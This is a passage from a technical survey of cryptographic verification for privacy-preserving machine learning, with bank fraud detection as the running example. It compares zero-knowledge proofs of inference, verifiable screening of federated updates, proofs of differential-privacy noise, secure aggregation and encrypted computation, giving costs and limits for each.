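These times are only roughly comparable because the machines ranged from 192 processor cores for zkComposer to single GPUs for Sable and FlashProve. FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, because they reveal some values from inside the computation. Proving time also depends heavily on the software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that proving one VGG16 prediction took 88.3 seconds with zkCNN and 2.2 seconds with the newer zkPyTorch.

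Fraud detectors are far smaller than these models, but their proofs may not be proportionally faster to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 6.3 seconds for one type of network block whether it was 64 or 768 values wide, because the circuit had a fixed size. If a proof took one second, a million payments would take 11.6 days on one machine, while Vos and colleagues' encrypted bank check would take about an hour and a half. Proofs are therefore better suited to large payments or occasional audits than to every card purchase. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a tool that converts ordinary models, so a builder doesn't have to design the circuit by hand.

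Faster methods give weaker guarantees. The lightweight scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's parameters. FlashProve-Next checks only a random sample of steps, and by default tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. This can expose a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model, but it allows too much error for a detector, where one altered step can turn an alert into an approval.

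### Did the server screen the updates fairly?

In federated learning, a server may screen participants' updates for sabotage, and the participants have to trust that it does so honestly. Han and colleagues let the server prove it. Their screening has two stages:

1. The server compares each participant's model with the last shared model and with that participant's previous one. If any similarity is below a set level, the second stage begins.
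2. The server measures each model's distance from the last shared model, and removes models whose distance is more than λ standard deviations above the average.

The proof covers both stages and hides the models from the other participants, though the server still sees every model. To save time, both stages use only the second-to-last layer, which has 7,936 of the 1.2 million parameters in the smallest network. Proving took 33 seconds per round for that network and 100 seconds for the largest. Each proof was 128 bytes and took 3 milliseconds to check. These times are fast for the field. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes a similar system that needed more than 170 seconds to prove detection and aggregation for a simple network.

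An attacker who knows about the shortcut can hide the damage in other layers. Han and colleagues therefore use all the parameters against attackers who adapt, but report no proving times for that version. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, proving would take about 83 minutes per round for the smallest network.

Han and colleagues call the rule the 3σ rule but set λ to 0.5. With ten participants, a threshold of 3 would never remove anyone, because none of ten values can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above their average. With λ = 0.5 and normally distributed distances, the second stage would remove about three in ten participants even if all were honest. The proof shows that the server applied the agreed rule, but not that the rule is a good one.

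### Proving that hidden updates are well formed

Under secure aggregation the server can't screen updates, so Nguyen and Thai have each participant run the agreed check on its own update and prove that the update passed. Pedersen commitments let the server link these proofs to the total, because multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. If three banks commit to 5, 7 and 9, the product is a commitment to 21, and the server can check that the decrypted sum matches.

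The simplest useful statement to prove is that an update's norm is within an agreed limit. DP needs this limit when each party adds part of the noise under secure aggregation, since one bank that skips clipping could shift the sum by far more than the noise covers. *WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu) compares two systems that prove such limits for 500 participants and 19,000 parameters. RoFL needed 40 to 47 seconds and between 1.4 and 4.5 MB per participant, while ACORN needed about 6.6 seconds and 5.7 KB.

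An update within the limit can still be harmful. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, make each participant prove a weight based on how well its update g agrees with a reference update g* that a server computes from a small trusted dataset:

weight = max(0, cosine similarity of g and g*) · ‖g*‖ / ‖g‖.

If g* is (3, 4), an update of (6, 8) points the same way but is twice as long, so its weight is 0.5. An update of (−6, −8) gets weight 0. The participants encrypt their weighted updates, one server adds them up, and a second server decrypts only the total. With 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds when a server calculated the weights under fully homomorphic encryption.

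Fan and colleagues say that the proof also covers the encryption, but their timings make this doubtful. With 304,000 parameters, encrypting took 76 seconds and proving only 8.4 seconds, although proving a calculation normally takes far longer than doing it. If the timed proof leaves out the encryption, a participant could prove the weight of one update and send another. The scheme also requires that the two servers don't collude. The second server creates the keys for the proofs, and it could forge proofs if it did this dishonestly.

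Checks on updates don't show whether the training data were genuine, and contaminated data can make an autoencoder miss anomalies. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) has water plants prove that their hidden sensor data obey physical rules, such as a tank's level changing with the flow in and out. The proof checks 32 randomly chosen rows out of 1,024 and allows one violation. It accepted honest data 98.5% of the time and rejected replayed attack data 99.8% of the time. A proof took 12 seconds to make and 0.29 seconds to verify.

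Against attackers who altered their data to obey the rules, the system prevented 78% of the loss in recall on the targeted attacks. But the proof doesn't show that the update came from the checked data, so a plant could prove facts about honest data and train on different data. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also note that a hidden check doesn't reveal the reason for a rejection, though knowing the reason would help an honest plant find a broken sensor.

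### Proving that the noise is real

Customers can't see whether a bank added noise during training. An audit can expose a false claim, but *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that no test of the finished model alone can confirm that training satisfied DP. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm this if it covers the steps that the guarantee relies on.

The difficulty is the randomness. If the bank picks the noise, it can pick zero, and if an auditor picks it, the auditor can subtract it. The solution is to let both contribute. Suppose a company wants to publish its 40 failed logins with Laplace noise at ε = 1:

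1. The company commits to a secret random number from 0 to 999, say 417.
2. The auditor sends another, say 850.
3. The company adds them and drops the thousands, which gives 267.
4. It looks up position 267 of 1,000 in an ordered list of Laplace values, which is −0.63, and publishes 40 − 0.63, rounded to 39.
5. It proves that it followed these steps with the committed number and the committed login records.

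The company chose its number before seeing the auditor's, and the auditor never learns 417, so neither can control or remove the noise. A real system needs much longer random numbers, because the guarantee depends on rare, large noise values that a list of 1,000 leaves out. *VDDP* (2025) criticises an earlier design because it must list every possible noise value, and instead uses whole-number noise, which suits cryptography better. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) also reports that common DP mechanisms translate poorly into circuits.

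Proving a whole DP-SGD run is much harder, since the proof has to cover random sampling, clipping and noise at every step. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, which does this without showing the auditor the data or the model. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), its auditor has to stay online throughout and gets no proof to pass on to customers. A bank that trains for 10,000 steps with batches of 600 computes six million separate gradients. If each took a tenth of a second to prove, the whole run would take about a week. A detector that counts payments in 240 cells needs only 240 noise values and a proof of the counts, so verifiable noise is much more practical for simple detectors.

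A proof doesn't check the design either. If the agreed circuit understates the sensitivity, the bank can produce a valid proof even though the program adds too little noise.

### The four methods side by side

| | Noise under DP | Secure aggregation | Encrypted computation | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Whether any one record is in the data | Each party's value | The inputs and intermediate results | The prover's data, and the model if the prover commits to it |
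| From whom | Anyone who sees the output | The server and the other parties | The computers that do the calculation | The verifier |
| What stays visible | A noisy answer | The exact sum | The exact answer, to whoever may decrypt it | The exact statement proved |
| Cost in detection | Small for common patterns, severe for rare ones | Only rounding | Only rounding and approximation | Only rounding |
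| Cost in computing | Little for counts, more for training | Up to twice the traffic | High, 85 times slower per round in the ByzSFL comparison | High for the prover, usually low for the verifier |
| What users must trust | Whoever adds the noise, and the code | That too few parties collude to expose a value | The key holder, or that the computers don't collude | The proof system, its setup in some cases, and the source of the data |
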